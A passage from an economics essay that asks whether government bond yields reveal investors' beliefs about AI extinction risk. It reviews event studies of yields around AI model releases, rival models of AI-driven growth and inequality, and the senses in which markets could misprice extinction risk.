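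With only thirty dates, unrelated news can affect the results. GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out on the same day in March 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. To find out how much yields move around ordinary dates, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random trading days, each with as many days in each year as there were releases, and measured yields around these placebo dates in the same way.

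Long-term yields fell around the real releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The fall lasted about six weeks and usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Outsiders sometimes see a model early, which could explain part of the fall before the release. For example, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

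A release can also disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi used a question on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The question asks when a single AI system will first pass a demanding test of human-like conversation, show general skill with robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13.

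The table shows how likely a change in yields at least as extreme as the observed one would be if releases had no effect. These probabilities come from the placebo dates and are adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

| Releases | Within 15 trading days either side | Within 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 that brought the forecast forward | 0.7% | 4.0% |
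| 13 that pushed the forecast back | 97.6% | 74.4% |

There is good evidence that yields fell within three weeks of releases that suggested faster progress, but weaker evidence that they stayed lower for six weeks. Because one company's release may prompt another's, Andrews and Farboodi also ran a more cautious test, which shifted the whole history of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. In that test, the chance of a result this extreme for the 17 releases was 3% over three weeks and 12% over six weeks.

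No single release accounts for the pattern, although leaving out certain combinations of two or three can make it statistically insignificant. The pattern also remains when Andrews and Farboodi control for stock-market volatility, the tone of the news and surprises in economic data.

The direction is the opposite of what the interest-rate argument predicts, because faster progress should bring both explosive growth and any danger of extinction closer.

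Yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases, so bad news about progress doesn't have the reverse effect either. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the forecast probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around the 13 releases and 1.3 points around the 17. The explanation is plausible but rests mostly on releases from 2022 and 2023, because by the autumn of 2023 the forecast was above 95% and had little room to rise.

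### What the fall could mean

Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model to convert the fall in yields into a change in beliefs. It counts extinction and unlimited abundance together as one "extreme outcome", since money would be worthless after either. They set 1/σ at 2 and look at the rates that inflation-linked bonds imply for loans starting in ten years, when AI may have begun to change growth. These rates fell by 0.098 percentage points around the average release, which gives

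change in yearly chance of an extreme outcome + 2 × change in yearly growth = −0.098

If expected growth stayed the same, investors cut their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or abundance by 0.098 points. If that estimate stayed the same, they cut their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points. Other combinations also fit the equation, including some in which fear increased. For example, if a release lowered expected growth by 0.1 points, the equation implies that the estimated chance of an extreme outcome rose by about 0.1 points.

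Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields, by making people save as a precaution. Andrews and Farboodi test this by comparing rates on loans that cover different future periods. Someone who is unsure whether the economy will grow by 1% or 5% a year is less sure how rich she will be the further ahead she looks, so this kind of uncertainty should lower rates most on the most distant loans. But rates fell by about the same amount whether the loan covered only year 11 or all of years 11 to 20, so uncertainty about growth probably explains little of the fall.

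Added up over 30 releases, the implied changes lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 points, or yearly growth by 1.5 points. These large totals are exaggerated because the periods around the releases overlap. Each period lasts 61 trading days, so 30 of them make 1,830 days, but the whole study covers only a little more than 800, so many days are counted two or more times. Andrews and Farboodi correct for this overlap in their main results but use plain averages here, so even the figure for a single release may include the effects of neighboring releases.

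Investors could also have changed their minds between releases. The 30-year real yield rose by more than a percentage point between the end of 2022 and March 2026, so rises at other times more than offset the falls around releases.

### What the ratio of two bonds rules out

Andrews and Farboodi divide the price of an ordinary government bond by the price of an inflation-linked bond that pays on the same day. The chance of extinction cancels out of this ratio, so they can use it to test whether changing fears of an extreme outcome explain the whole fall in yields.

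Suppose an ordinary bond that pays a dollar in 20 years yields 4.5% and costs 41.5 cents, while an inflation-linked one yields 2.5% and costs 61 cents. The ordinary bond's price is about 0.68 times the other's. If investors lower their estimate of the yearly extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, both yields fall by the same amount and both prices rise by about 2%, to 42.3 and 62.3 cents, so the ratio stays at 0.68.

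However, the ratio rose for long-term bonds around the releases. The rise was only marginally significant for nine-year bonds but was clearer for longer ones. Ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, so a change in the chance of an extreme outcome can't have been the only cause. The difference suggests that investors also began to expect lower inflation in the long run.

Suppose ordinary yields fall by 0.15 percentage points and inflation-linked yields by 0.10. Lower expected inflation can explain the extra 0.05 points in ordinary yields. Reduced fear of extinction could explain all of the 0.10-point fall that both bonds share, but so could weaker growth, and comparing the yields can't distinguish between the two. Small changes in one yield relative to the other can also occur because inflation-linked bonds are harder to trade.

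### Who expects to gain from AI

The simple model treats everybody as one household. In Maresca's 2026 model, the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to lose from AI, so the safe interest rate falls to near zero despite growth of 11% a year. The extra return on shares also rises from 6% to more than 20%, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution.

The interest-rate formula shows how unequal growth in spending can keep the safe rate low. Suppose impatience is 1%, σ is 1 and uncertainty has little effect. If everyone's spending grows by 11% a year, the safe rate is 12%. But if the people keenest to hold safe bonds are workers who expect their spending to shrink by 1% a year, they will accept a rate of zero. The owners of AI companies would want to borrow at that rate, but borrowing limits or the risk of their investments may hold them back.

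In Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, rates can fall even if nobody becomes poorer. AI takes over tasks that workers used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. Wealthy owners save more of what they have, and their savings drive down the long-run interest rate to

ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. Doubling the owners' wealth lowers it to 1.3%. Workers' wages still rise in this model, although their share of total income falls.

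This explanation does not easily account for which yields fell most. The January 2026 version of Caballero's paper emphasized that growing wealth lowers the return investors require. The July version adds that building data centers and other capital first raises interest rates, which fall only after the boom has changed the economy. Caballero reads the falls in yields around AI releases as news about that distant future. If investors expected a boom followed by a glut of savings, short-term yields should have risen while long-term yields fell. But Andrews and Farboodi found that inflation-linked yields fell most at short maturities around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress.

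Share prices give little support to either explanation. If investors expected a release to bring large gains to the owners of capital, the stock market should have risen. But the S&P 500 and Nvidia moved much as they did around the placebo dates. This evidence is not decisive, because share prices are noisy and because OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have gained most, were not publicly traded at the time.

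Both models make a low yield weaker evidence that investors don't fear extinction. A higher yield is also hard to interpret, because in Maresca's earlier model the prospect of advanced AI raised interest rates without any risk of extinction.

### Whether AI makes government debt safer

So far, we have assumed that the bonds are safe and that only people's need for money changes. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Lustig, Kung and Paron, April 2026) argues that AI makes the bonds safer. When the economy grows faster, the government collects much more tax but spends only a little more, so it can repay its debts more easily.

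The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, estimates that if growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower over the next decade, the government will lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion on programs such as Social Security and Medicare. Lustig, Kung and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth makes the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more, a gain of about 4%. If investors fully took this into account, ordinary yields would fall by about 0.7 points.

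The explanation needs only small changes in expected growth. Lustig and his co-authors report that the ten-year yield fell by an average of 0.09 percentage points around the 17 releases in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study. By their calculations, each release would have had to raise expected growth by 0.013 percentage points a year to explain that fall. Investors could therefore have become more optimistic about AI while yields fell.

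Some evidence is consistent with investors seeing government debt as safer. Expected inflation fell, as it might if investors thought the government was less likely to let inflation erode its debts. The bond manager PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases to a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. Investors would accept a lower premium if long-term government debt seemed safer.

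More direct tests give less support to the idea that investors thought the United States was less likely to default. The price of insurance against a default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the price of five-year insurance, even though five-year yields fell. The gap between company and government bond yields should also have widened after good news about AI, as government bonds became relatively more attractive. It widened around the 13 disappointing releases instead. Company bonds are an imperfect comparison, though, because AI can make some companies safer too.

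The calculation by Lustig and his co-authors also implies that extinction risk could affect government bonds more than the simple formula suggests. They expect the government to run deficits with a present value of $12.5 trillion over the next 30 years. Investors hold the debt, worth $32.1 trillion, because they expect surpluses worth $44.6 trillion after 2055. If investors saw a 10% chance of extinction in about 2055, and the deficits until then went ahead, the expected surpluses would be worth about $4.5 trillion less, or 14% of the value of the debt. The government repays old bonds by selling new ones, so investors who doubt there will be taxpayers after 2055 might hesitate to buy new bonds long before then.

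### When a survivable disaster hides the risk of extinction

Andrews and Farboodi mention Chen's model as another reason yields might fall. Households in that model fear a jump in AI productivity that would cut their own spending by 25%, so they want assets that will still pay out afterward, including safe bonds.

An AI breakthrough might cost people their livelihoods, or it might kill everyone. Fear of losing a livelihood lowers the safe interest rate, while fear of extinction raises it. When 1/σ is 2, a dollar is worth about 1.8 times as much to someone whose spending has fallen by a quarter. The table shows how the safe rate changes if the yearly chance of a breakthrough rises by one percentage point.

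| Share of breakthroughs that kill everyone | Change in the safe interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.78 points |
| 20% | −0.42 points |
| 44% | 0 |
| 70% | +0.47 points |
| 100% | +1 point |

If investors think a fifth of such breakthroughs would be fatal, yields fall when investors become more worried about extinction, so it would be wrong to read a fall as a sign of less fear. To lower rates by the 0.098 points that Andrews and Farboodi measured, the yearly chance of a breakthrough would have to rise by 0.23 points, which would add 0.05 points of extinction risk.

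The test for uncertainty about growth doesn't rule this out. A constant yearly chance of a sudden loss lowers the rates on near and distant loans by the same amount, which is the pattern Andrews and Farboodi found. But Chen's model predicts that AI shares should gain along with bonds, because both insure against the loss of a livelihood. The flat response of Nvidia's shares is evidence against the model, but it is weak for the reasons already given.

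### Open and closed models

All the explanations so far assume that progress in AI lowers yields. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) found that the effect on yields may depend on who can use the technology. Most of the releases in Andrews and Farboodi's study were closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases.

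Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the open ones. Across all 47, they hardly changed. The difference between the two groups is more certain than the rise around open releases, which in some tests is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Björkegren also found that it made little difference whether Metaculus forecasts moved forward or back, which casts some doubt on the split between the 17 and the 13.

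Andrews and Farboodi later added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open. Yields still fell around releases that brought the forecast forward, but the result was less significant.

Someone who accepts the interest-rate argument could read Björkegren's result as a sign that investors fear open models. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called releasing them a "sheer catastrophe", because nobody can take a dangerous model back once people have copied it. If bond investors agreed, yields should rise when an open model appears.

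But supporters of open models expect them to spread the benefits of AI more widely, which would also raise yields. Ordinary households would save less because they expected to become richer, reversing the effect in Maresca's model. Companies might also borrow to adapt open models and run them on their own computers. Björkegren points out that open and closed models use much the same technology, so the response may have more to do with how AI spreads than with how powerful it is. The release dates might also coincide with other news, since the two kinds of model come from different companies, often in different countries.

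### The rise in yields in 2026

In 2026 yields rose by far more than they had moved around a typical release. In May the 30-year US yield reached its highest level since 2007. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), analysts attributed the rise to fears of inflation, changing expectations about the central bank and borrowing by technology companies. Meta, Oracle and others had already raised $250 billion that year.

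Yields were still high when the extinction warnings came in September. That week, the ten-year US yield passed 5%, and the ten-year inflation-linked yield reached its highest level since 2008. Reports at the time attributed the rise to oil prices and inflation, but anyone who had accepted the interest-rate argument might have taken it as confirmation that investors had begun to fear extinction.

Inflation-linked bonds already compensate their owners for higher prices, so inflation alone can't explain the rise in their yields. But inflation can raise real yields indirectly if investors expect the central bank to respond by keeping interest rates well above inflation. This seems to have happened in the spring. PIMCO calculates that the ten-year yield rose by 0.51 percentage points between late February, just before the attack on Iran, and May 27. It attributes 0.38 points to expectations of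 higher short-term rates and the other 0.13 to a higher term premium.

That division doesn't rule out fear of extinction as a factor. If investors thought extinction risk would begin in 2030, they would demand higher rates for lending after that date. The underlying model has only two categories, so it would record this as higher expected rates or a higher term premium.

Borrowing by AI companies could also raise bond yields. When companies sell more bonds, all borrowers may have to offer higher yields to attract enough buyers. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) explains that this effect is strongest when investors see the companies' bonds as close substitutes for government bonds. Since the autumn of 2025, many large technology companies have had to pay a wider margin over the government's rate, so their bonds have become less close substitutes. Andrews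 and Farboodi list this demand for investment as a reason to expect AI progress to raise yields, but they found that yields fell around AI model releases.

Each cause should leave other traces besides a higher yield:

| Cause | Inflation-linked yields | Gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields | Other traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| More fear of extinction | Rise | No change | Similar rises in other countries |
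| Higher expected inflation | Little direct change | Widens | Forecasters expect faster price rises |
| Tighter monetary policy | Rise, mostly for shorter bonds | Narrows, if investors expect it to work | Higher expected short-term rates |
| More borrowing by AI companies | Rise | Little change | Companies sell more bonds and pay wider margins |
| Faster expected growth | Rise | Little change | Forecasters expect faster growth |
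| Less trust in US government debt | Rise | Widens, if investors fear inflation | Default insurance costs more |

The gap between the two yields can help rule out a pure inflation scare, but it can't separate fear of extinction from growth or borrowing. Comparing countries helps a little more. Extinction would cancel every government's debts, so investors who feared it should demand a higher real return from Germany and Japan as well as from the United States. Doubts about American debt alone would not raise real returns in all three countries, but an oil shock or a worldwide AI boom would.

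The effect of fear on yields could also be too small to detect. If fear of extinction had caused one tenth of the 0.51-point rise in the spring, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years by about half a percentage point. That would be a large change for people who had never considered the danger, but it would add only 0.05 points to the yield. Andrews and Farboodi needed 30 releases and thousands of placebo dates to detect average changes about twice that size, and the September warnings provide only one week of data.

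A researcher could collect a longer list of warnings, such as resignations and public statements by AI scientists, and compare how yields moved on those dates with how they moved on placebo dates. The results would still be ambiguous, because a warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to kill everyone is also news that AI may soon be very powerful. Investors who ignored the danger might still expect faster growth or more borrowing for data centers, either of which would raise yields.

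Asking investors why they traded would help more than another yield series. The S&P analyst's remark that the end of civilization doesn't come up in meetings is a small piece of evidence of this kind, against fear of extinction as the cause.

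## What it means to say that extinction risk is mispriced

If bond investors never discuss the end of civilization, someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may say that they have mispriced the danger. That complaint can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Prices allow a riskless profit | Two sets of assets that make the same payments but cost different amounts |
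| Prices misstate what traders believe | A separate measure of traders' beliefs that disagrees with the implied probability |
| Traders' beliefs are wrong | A better estimate of the risk than theirs |
| Prices leave out harm to other people | A measure of what survival is worth to everyone, including people who own no assets |

### Riskless profits

Suppose a bond that pays a dollar in 20 years costs 61 cents. A trader can secure the same dollar for 60 cents by buying a ten-year bond and agreeing today on the rate at which she will lend out the proceeds for another ten years. She does this, sells the 20-year bond and keeps a cent. In 20 years the dollar she receives covers the dollar she owes, so she can't lose. Economists call this arbitrage, and traders compete so hard for such profits that large price gaps seldom last.

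A gap like this would be a clear pricing error, but it wouldn't be evidence about extinction risk, because the trader makes her cent whether h is zero or 10%. A mistaken belief about extinction doesn't open a gap either, because arbitrage makes prices consistent with one another without making them match the true probabilities. Suppose tickets on a fair coin cost 60 cents for heads and 40 cents for tails. Heads looks overpriced, but the two tickets together cost a dollar and pay a dollar, so no combination of them earns a certain profit.

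Incomplete markets leave still more room for error, because several discount factors can fit all the prices and each can imply a different probability of the same event. Even a complete market would not determine the probability of extinction, because the discount factor M is zero if humanity goes extinct.

A trader who is sure that investors underestimate the danger can still borrow or short bonds, but this is a bet that loses money if humanity survives. Borrowing is a guaranteed gain only if she is certain that humanity will be extinct before the debt is due. Chow and colleagues estimated that bond investors stood to lose $1 trillion, but this was likewise a forecast based on future interest rates, not a profit that a trader could lock in.

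### Whose beliefs an interest rate reflects

When traders disagree, it is hard to say whether prices misstate their beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, observe that it isn't obvious what a correct price would be if people differ in patience and attitude to risk. They avoid the problem by assuming that the total amount people have to spend is the same in every outcome. If all traders then agree, the price of a ticket equals the probability that it pays out. Extinction rules out that assumption, but interest rates still combine people's beliefs in a definite way.

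Suppose everyone has logarithmic utility and the same impatience, and that group i believes the yearly extinction risk is hᵢ. By the Euler equation, the group's spending grows at r − ρ − hᵢ a year for as long as humanity survives. Growth in total spending, g, is the average of these rates, weighted by each group's share of spending, sᵢ. Solving for the interest rate gives

r = ρ + g + Σ sᵢhᵢ

The last term is the average extinction risk that people believe in, weighted by how much they spend.

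Take two groups that spend the same amount. One believes h is 2%, and the other sees no risk. The average is 1%, so if impatience and growth are also 1% each, the interest rate is 3%. At that rate the worried group's spending stays level, while the calm group's spending grows by 2% a year. After 30 years of survival, the worried group's share of spending has fallen from 50% to

e^(−0.6) / (1 + e^(−0.6)) ≈ 35%

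Extinction risk now adds only 0.7 points to the interest rate, though no one has changed their mind. An observer who allowed correctly for impatience and growth would first have reported a 1% risk, although nobody believed that figure, and then wrongly concluded that people had become less afraid. The shift would be slower if people were less willing to move spending between years. With a σ of 0.5, the worried group would still have a 43% share.

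Bond prices would mislead the observer even on the first day. Lenders can foresee that the worried group will have less influence on interest rates in future, so the rate agreed today for a loan that starts in 30 years is already 2.7%. An observer who compared bonds of different lengths might conclude that investors expected the danger to fade, even though one group expects it to last forever and the other thinks it doesn't exist.

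The weights also differ from shares of wealth. Ignoring ordinary deaths, the worried group spends 3% of its wealth each year and the calm group spends 1%, so if they spend equal amounts, the worried group owns a quarter of the wealth. If they started with equal wealth instead, the worried group would do three quarters of the spending, and extinction risk would add 1.5 points to the rate. People who fear extinction therefore affect interest rates more than in proportion to their wealth, at least at first.

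Both groups are content to price a ten-year bond that pays a dollar at about 74 cents. The worried group thinks it has only an 82% chance of being alive to collect the dollar. The calm group expects to collect it, but also expects to be spending about a fifth more by then, so the dollar will matter less. Pennock and Wellman show more generally that trading brings people to agree on the value of what they can trade, but not necessarily on anything else.

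To show that interest rates don't accurately reflect investors' beliefs about extinction, a researcher would have to ask investors how likely they think extinction is, weight their answers by spending, and compare the result with the risk implied by bonds. Asking them to price a ticket that pays out on extinction wouldn't help. No one could collect the payout, so investors would price the ticket at zero however likely they thought extinction was.

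### Do accurate traders end up with the money?

A traditional defence of market prices is that people with accurate beliefs make money from people with inaccurate ones. As the people with accurate beliefs get richer, their beliefs influence prices more, so prices become more accurate even if nobody learns anything.

Suppose the true chance of a stock-market crash is 2% a year. One group of traders knows this. Another group, equally rich and patient, believes the chance is 0.5%, and the two groups trade crash tickets with each other. In a year without a crash, the accurate group loses about 1.5% of its wealth relative to the other group. In a crash, its relative wealth quadruples. After 30 years without a crash, the accurate group owns 39% of their combined wealth, but a single crash in that time would have raised its share to 72%. On average, it gains on the other group by about 1.3% a year,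 so it eventually owns almost everything, and the ticket price settles near the true probability.

Blume and Easley show that in such a market each group's share of wealth changes in the same way as a careful reasoner's confidence in that group's theory. The same is true of each group's share of spending in the extinction example. Someone who began by thinking an h of 2% and an h of zero equally likely, and who treated each year of survival as evidence, would give the 2% theory a 35% chance after 30 years. So there is some logic to the fall in the interest rate. But the market's starting odds came from how much each group happened to spend, which has nothing to do with how good its evidence was.

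People who correctly predict extinction can't profit from it, because nobody is left to trade once it happens. If the annual risk h really is 2%, humanity has a 55% chance of surviving for 30 years. If it does survive, observers will find that the worried group has lost wealth relative to everyone else. That doesn't prove the group chose badly, because its members enjoyed the extra spending in the early years.

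Traders with accurate beliefs don't always end up with the most wealth, even when people survive to collect. In Blume and Easley's model, a trader's long-run wealth depends on her patience as well as on how far her beliefs are from the truth. In the crash example, the group that believes in a 0.5% chance would end up with nearly all the wealth if its impatience were more than 1.3 percentage points lower than the accurate group's, and the crash ticket would stay underpriced forever. Fear of extinction affects saving in the same way as impatience, so it puts the worried group at a disadvantage of two percentage points a year for as long as the world lasts.

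These results also assume complete markets. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) prove that complete markets favour traders who learn correctly from evidence, other things being equal. They also show that this can fail in incomplete markets, where a trader's attitude to risk may also affect whether she keeps her wealth. Tarek Coury, who credits Alvaro Sandroni with a similar result for complete markets, finds that incomplete markets favour a range of beliefs, some of which never approach the truth, however patient the traders are.

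The theorems describe what happens after a very long time, so they are awkward to apply here. If h is 2% a year, the chance that anyone is still trading in 300 years is about one in 400.

### When traders themselves are wrong

Prices could reflect traders' beliefs perfectly and still misprice extinction risk, if those beliefs are wrong. Showing that they are wrong requires a better estimate than the traders have. This would be easy for house fires. The economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), puts the yearly chance of one at about 1 in 300, a figure based on long records. An insurer who thought the chance was 1 in 3,000 would soon learn from its claims that this was too low.

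Experience can't correct an estimate of extinction risk in this way. Humanity has a 74% chance of surviving for 30 years if h is 1%, and a 97% chance if h is 0.1%. Thirty years of survival are therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, and hardly any evidence if the risk comes from a technology that doesn't exist yet.

Experts don't supply an agreed standard either. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Those answers can't be converted into h because they don't separate extinction from loss of power. Someone who says investors are wrong therefore relies on an argument about AI, which investors can reject.

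Even a trader with a much better argument may be unable to move the price. She can profit from other investors' mistake only if they recognise it while there is still time to spend the money. Suppose h is 2%, and each year there is a 5% chance that other investors will recognise this. There is a 71% chance that they do so before extinction. But if she manages a fund whose clients leave after three bad years, the chance that other investors recognise it before her clients leave is only about 14%.

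Competition corrects overestimates of extinction risk more reliably than underestimates. If investors overestimated h by two percentage points, bonds would yield two points too much. A trader who saw the error could buy them, hold them for 30 years and end up with 82% more money than if yields had been right. She wouldn't need to persuade anyone else to make this profit. Competition would also remove some justified fear of extinction, since lenders get rich from high yields whenever they survive, even if the risk was real.

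Readers of the January 2023 post disagreed about whether a price can reflect information that traders have not thought about. One predicted that a search of trading firms' internal messages would find no estimates of how AI timelines affect interest rates, and that any trader who had made one would control too little money to affect prices. A defender of efficient markets replied that this meant rejecting the idea that prices already reflect public information. One answer was that firms might have no such estimates because nobody can profit from predicting when advanced AI will arrive. The defender doubted this, because firms would have had to think hard about how to make money from AI before reaching that conclusion.

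If firms are silent about extinction risk because analyzing it wouldn't be profitable, their silence is consistent with the efficient-market hypothesis. But this explanation weakens the case for reading extinction risk from prices, because low interest rates would then not reflect the firms' judgment of the danger. The post presented two possibilities: either markets are efficient and advanced AI is far away, or they are inefficient and badly underestimate how soon it will come. Those are nearly the only possibilities for an economic boom, because a trader who foresees it can profit when it arrives. For sudden extinction, the market can also be efficient, in that no one can reliably profit from public information, and still contain no estimate of the risk.

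Other readers brought up the start of 2020, when they thought careful observers could see a pandemic coming well before share prices fell. Scientists had warned of pandemics for decades and there had been many before, so if investors were slow to react to this one, they might be even slower to react to AI. But share prices did correct, and traders who had sold early made money within weeks, which they could still spend because the pandemic did not cause extinction.

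### Deaths that share prices leave out

Suppose traders know the true risk and prices reflect it exactly. A 1% chance of extinction in the near future takes 1% off the value of a share, so someone with $100,000 in shares loses $1,000.

Avoiding the danger to her life is worth far more to a shareholder than avoiding the loss on her shares. American regulators value a life saved by a safety rule at about $10 million, a figure based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. Jones applies this figure to extinction, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 a person, more than America's annual output per person. Her neighbour, who owns no shares, faces the same potential loss of life, which no share price reflects.

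The gap can reverse a company's decision. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion could release a new model that would raise its value by 5% if humanity survives, but would add a 0.1% chance of extinction. Investors who understand both effects would bid the company's value up by about $49 billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, the added risk costs each American $10,000, or $3.4 trillion for 340 million people, before counting anyone abroad.

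Many of the company's shareholders might prefer that it didn't release the model. Someone with $100,000 in its shares gains $4,900 and takes on a risk that costs her $10,000. But selling wouldn't make her safer, so she has no reason to sell, and the price rises anyway. The price accurately reflects the company's dividends, and in that sense the shares aren't mispriced.

Safety work has the opposite problem. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. It is worth $100 to each American, or $34 billion in total, but it adds only $10 million to the value of a $1 trillion company, so the company's owners won't pay for it. Leigh's lecture describes the same obstacle between countries. Each government gains when another pays to reduce the risk, so each has a reason to wait. People not yet born have the most to lose, but they can't vote, bargain, buy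 insurance or sue. Their interests affect prices only if people alive today act on them, for example by saving for descendants.

Jones estimates how much a society should spend if it acts together. In his model, people choose how much income x to give up in order to reduce the risk of extinction δ(x), which they face once, at the end of a period of about ten years. They maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

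where y is income and V is the value of the rest of their lives. In the main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's output would remove half of that part. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. If people cared about one future generation as large as the present one, they should spend 29.5%.

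The result is sensitive to how much spending reduces the risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and in a third of them the best amount to spend was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. The best amount still averaged 8.1% of output across all the simulations.

An extinction risk of 1% over ten years would add 0.1 percentage points to the ten-year interest rate, about the size of the average movement that Andrews and Farboodi found around AI releases. A risk that might justify spending more than a tenth of national output could therefore be almost impossible to detect in bond yields.

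Adding up the value of individual lives may not be the right way to measure the loss. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) replies to Jones by looking at what the United States has spent on asteroid protection. She estimates that about $3 billion bought a 1.2 in 100,000 reduction, over ten years, in the chance of a strike that would wipe out the American population. That is equivalent to saving about 4,000 lives at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones.

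Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, or that they may find small probabilities hard to judge. Surveys make the first explanation less likely, since only 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence at all. The low spending may also reflect the free-riding that Leigh describes, because American spending protects every country. The amount spent shows what one government has been willing to pay, which may be much less than survival is worth to its citizens.

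### Would more securities help?

New securities would let people move money between outcomes, but they wouldn't make an AI company pay for the danger it creates. Making the company liable for deaths wouldn't either, because no court would be left to enforce the law after extinction, so the company would have to pay in advance. Jones thinks the outcome without government action is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the money on safety research. In the example above, a charge equal to the full cost of the added risk would stop the release. But the government would first have to know that the model adds 0.1%, and it can't learn that from the company's share price.

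In 1986 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved that when markets are incomplete, a planner can generally make everyone better off by changing how much of each existing asset people hold. The new holdings change the later prices of goods, which can shift purchasing power toward people in the outcomes where they lack insurance. This well-known theorem might seem to support adding securities, but the planner in it can't create any new assets.

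The theorem probably applies to many of AI's effects on survivors. For example, workers can't buy full insurance against losing their careers to AI, so a planner might be able to help them by changing what people own. But the theorem doesn't apply to the missing ticket that would pay out on extinction, because after extinction there are no prices to change and nobody to receive purchasing power.

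Adding the ticket would change nothing, because no one would buy it. Pennock and Wellman call a market "operationally complete" if it lacks some securities but people can still make every trade that would benefit both sides. The economy with a worried group and a calm group is an example. Its only uncertainty is whether humanity survives, and ordinary bonds already let the worried group spend early and the calm group spend late.

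In practice people can't borrow so freely, and new contracts could make it easier for the two groups to bet with each other. But this might not leave them better off. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes a town that is deciding whether to renovate its pedestrian mall. All the residents support the work, half because they expect it to attract tourists and half because they expect a pleasant street without more tourists, so half of them are bound to be disappointed.

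Bets can have the same flaw. In another of their examples, two traders disagree about which of two outcomes is more likely. Each gives her pick a 60% chance, so both are glad to bet. But if the true chance of each outcome is between about 45% and 55%, both would do better on average by dividing everything equally.

The worried and calm groups can't both be right about extinction. The worried group will have given up later spending for nothing if there was never any danger, and the calm group will have saved for decades that never came if everyone dies in the fifth year. Contracts that made it easier to bet on extinction would let both groups stake more on their own view, so whichever group was wrong would lose more. We would have to weigh that harm against what the public would learn from the price.
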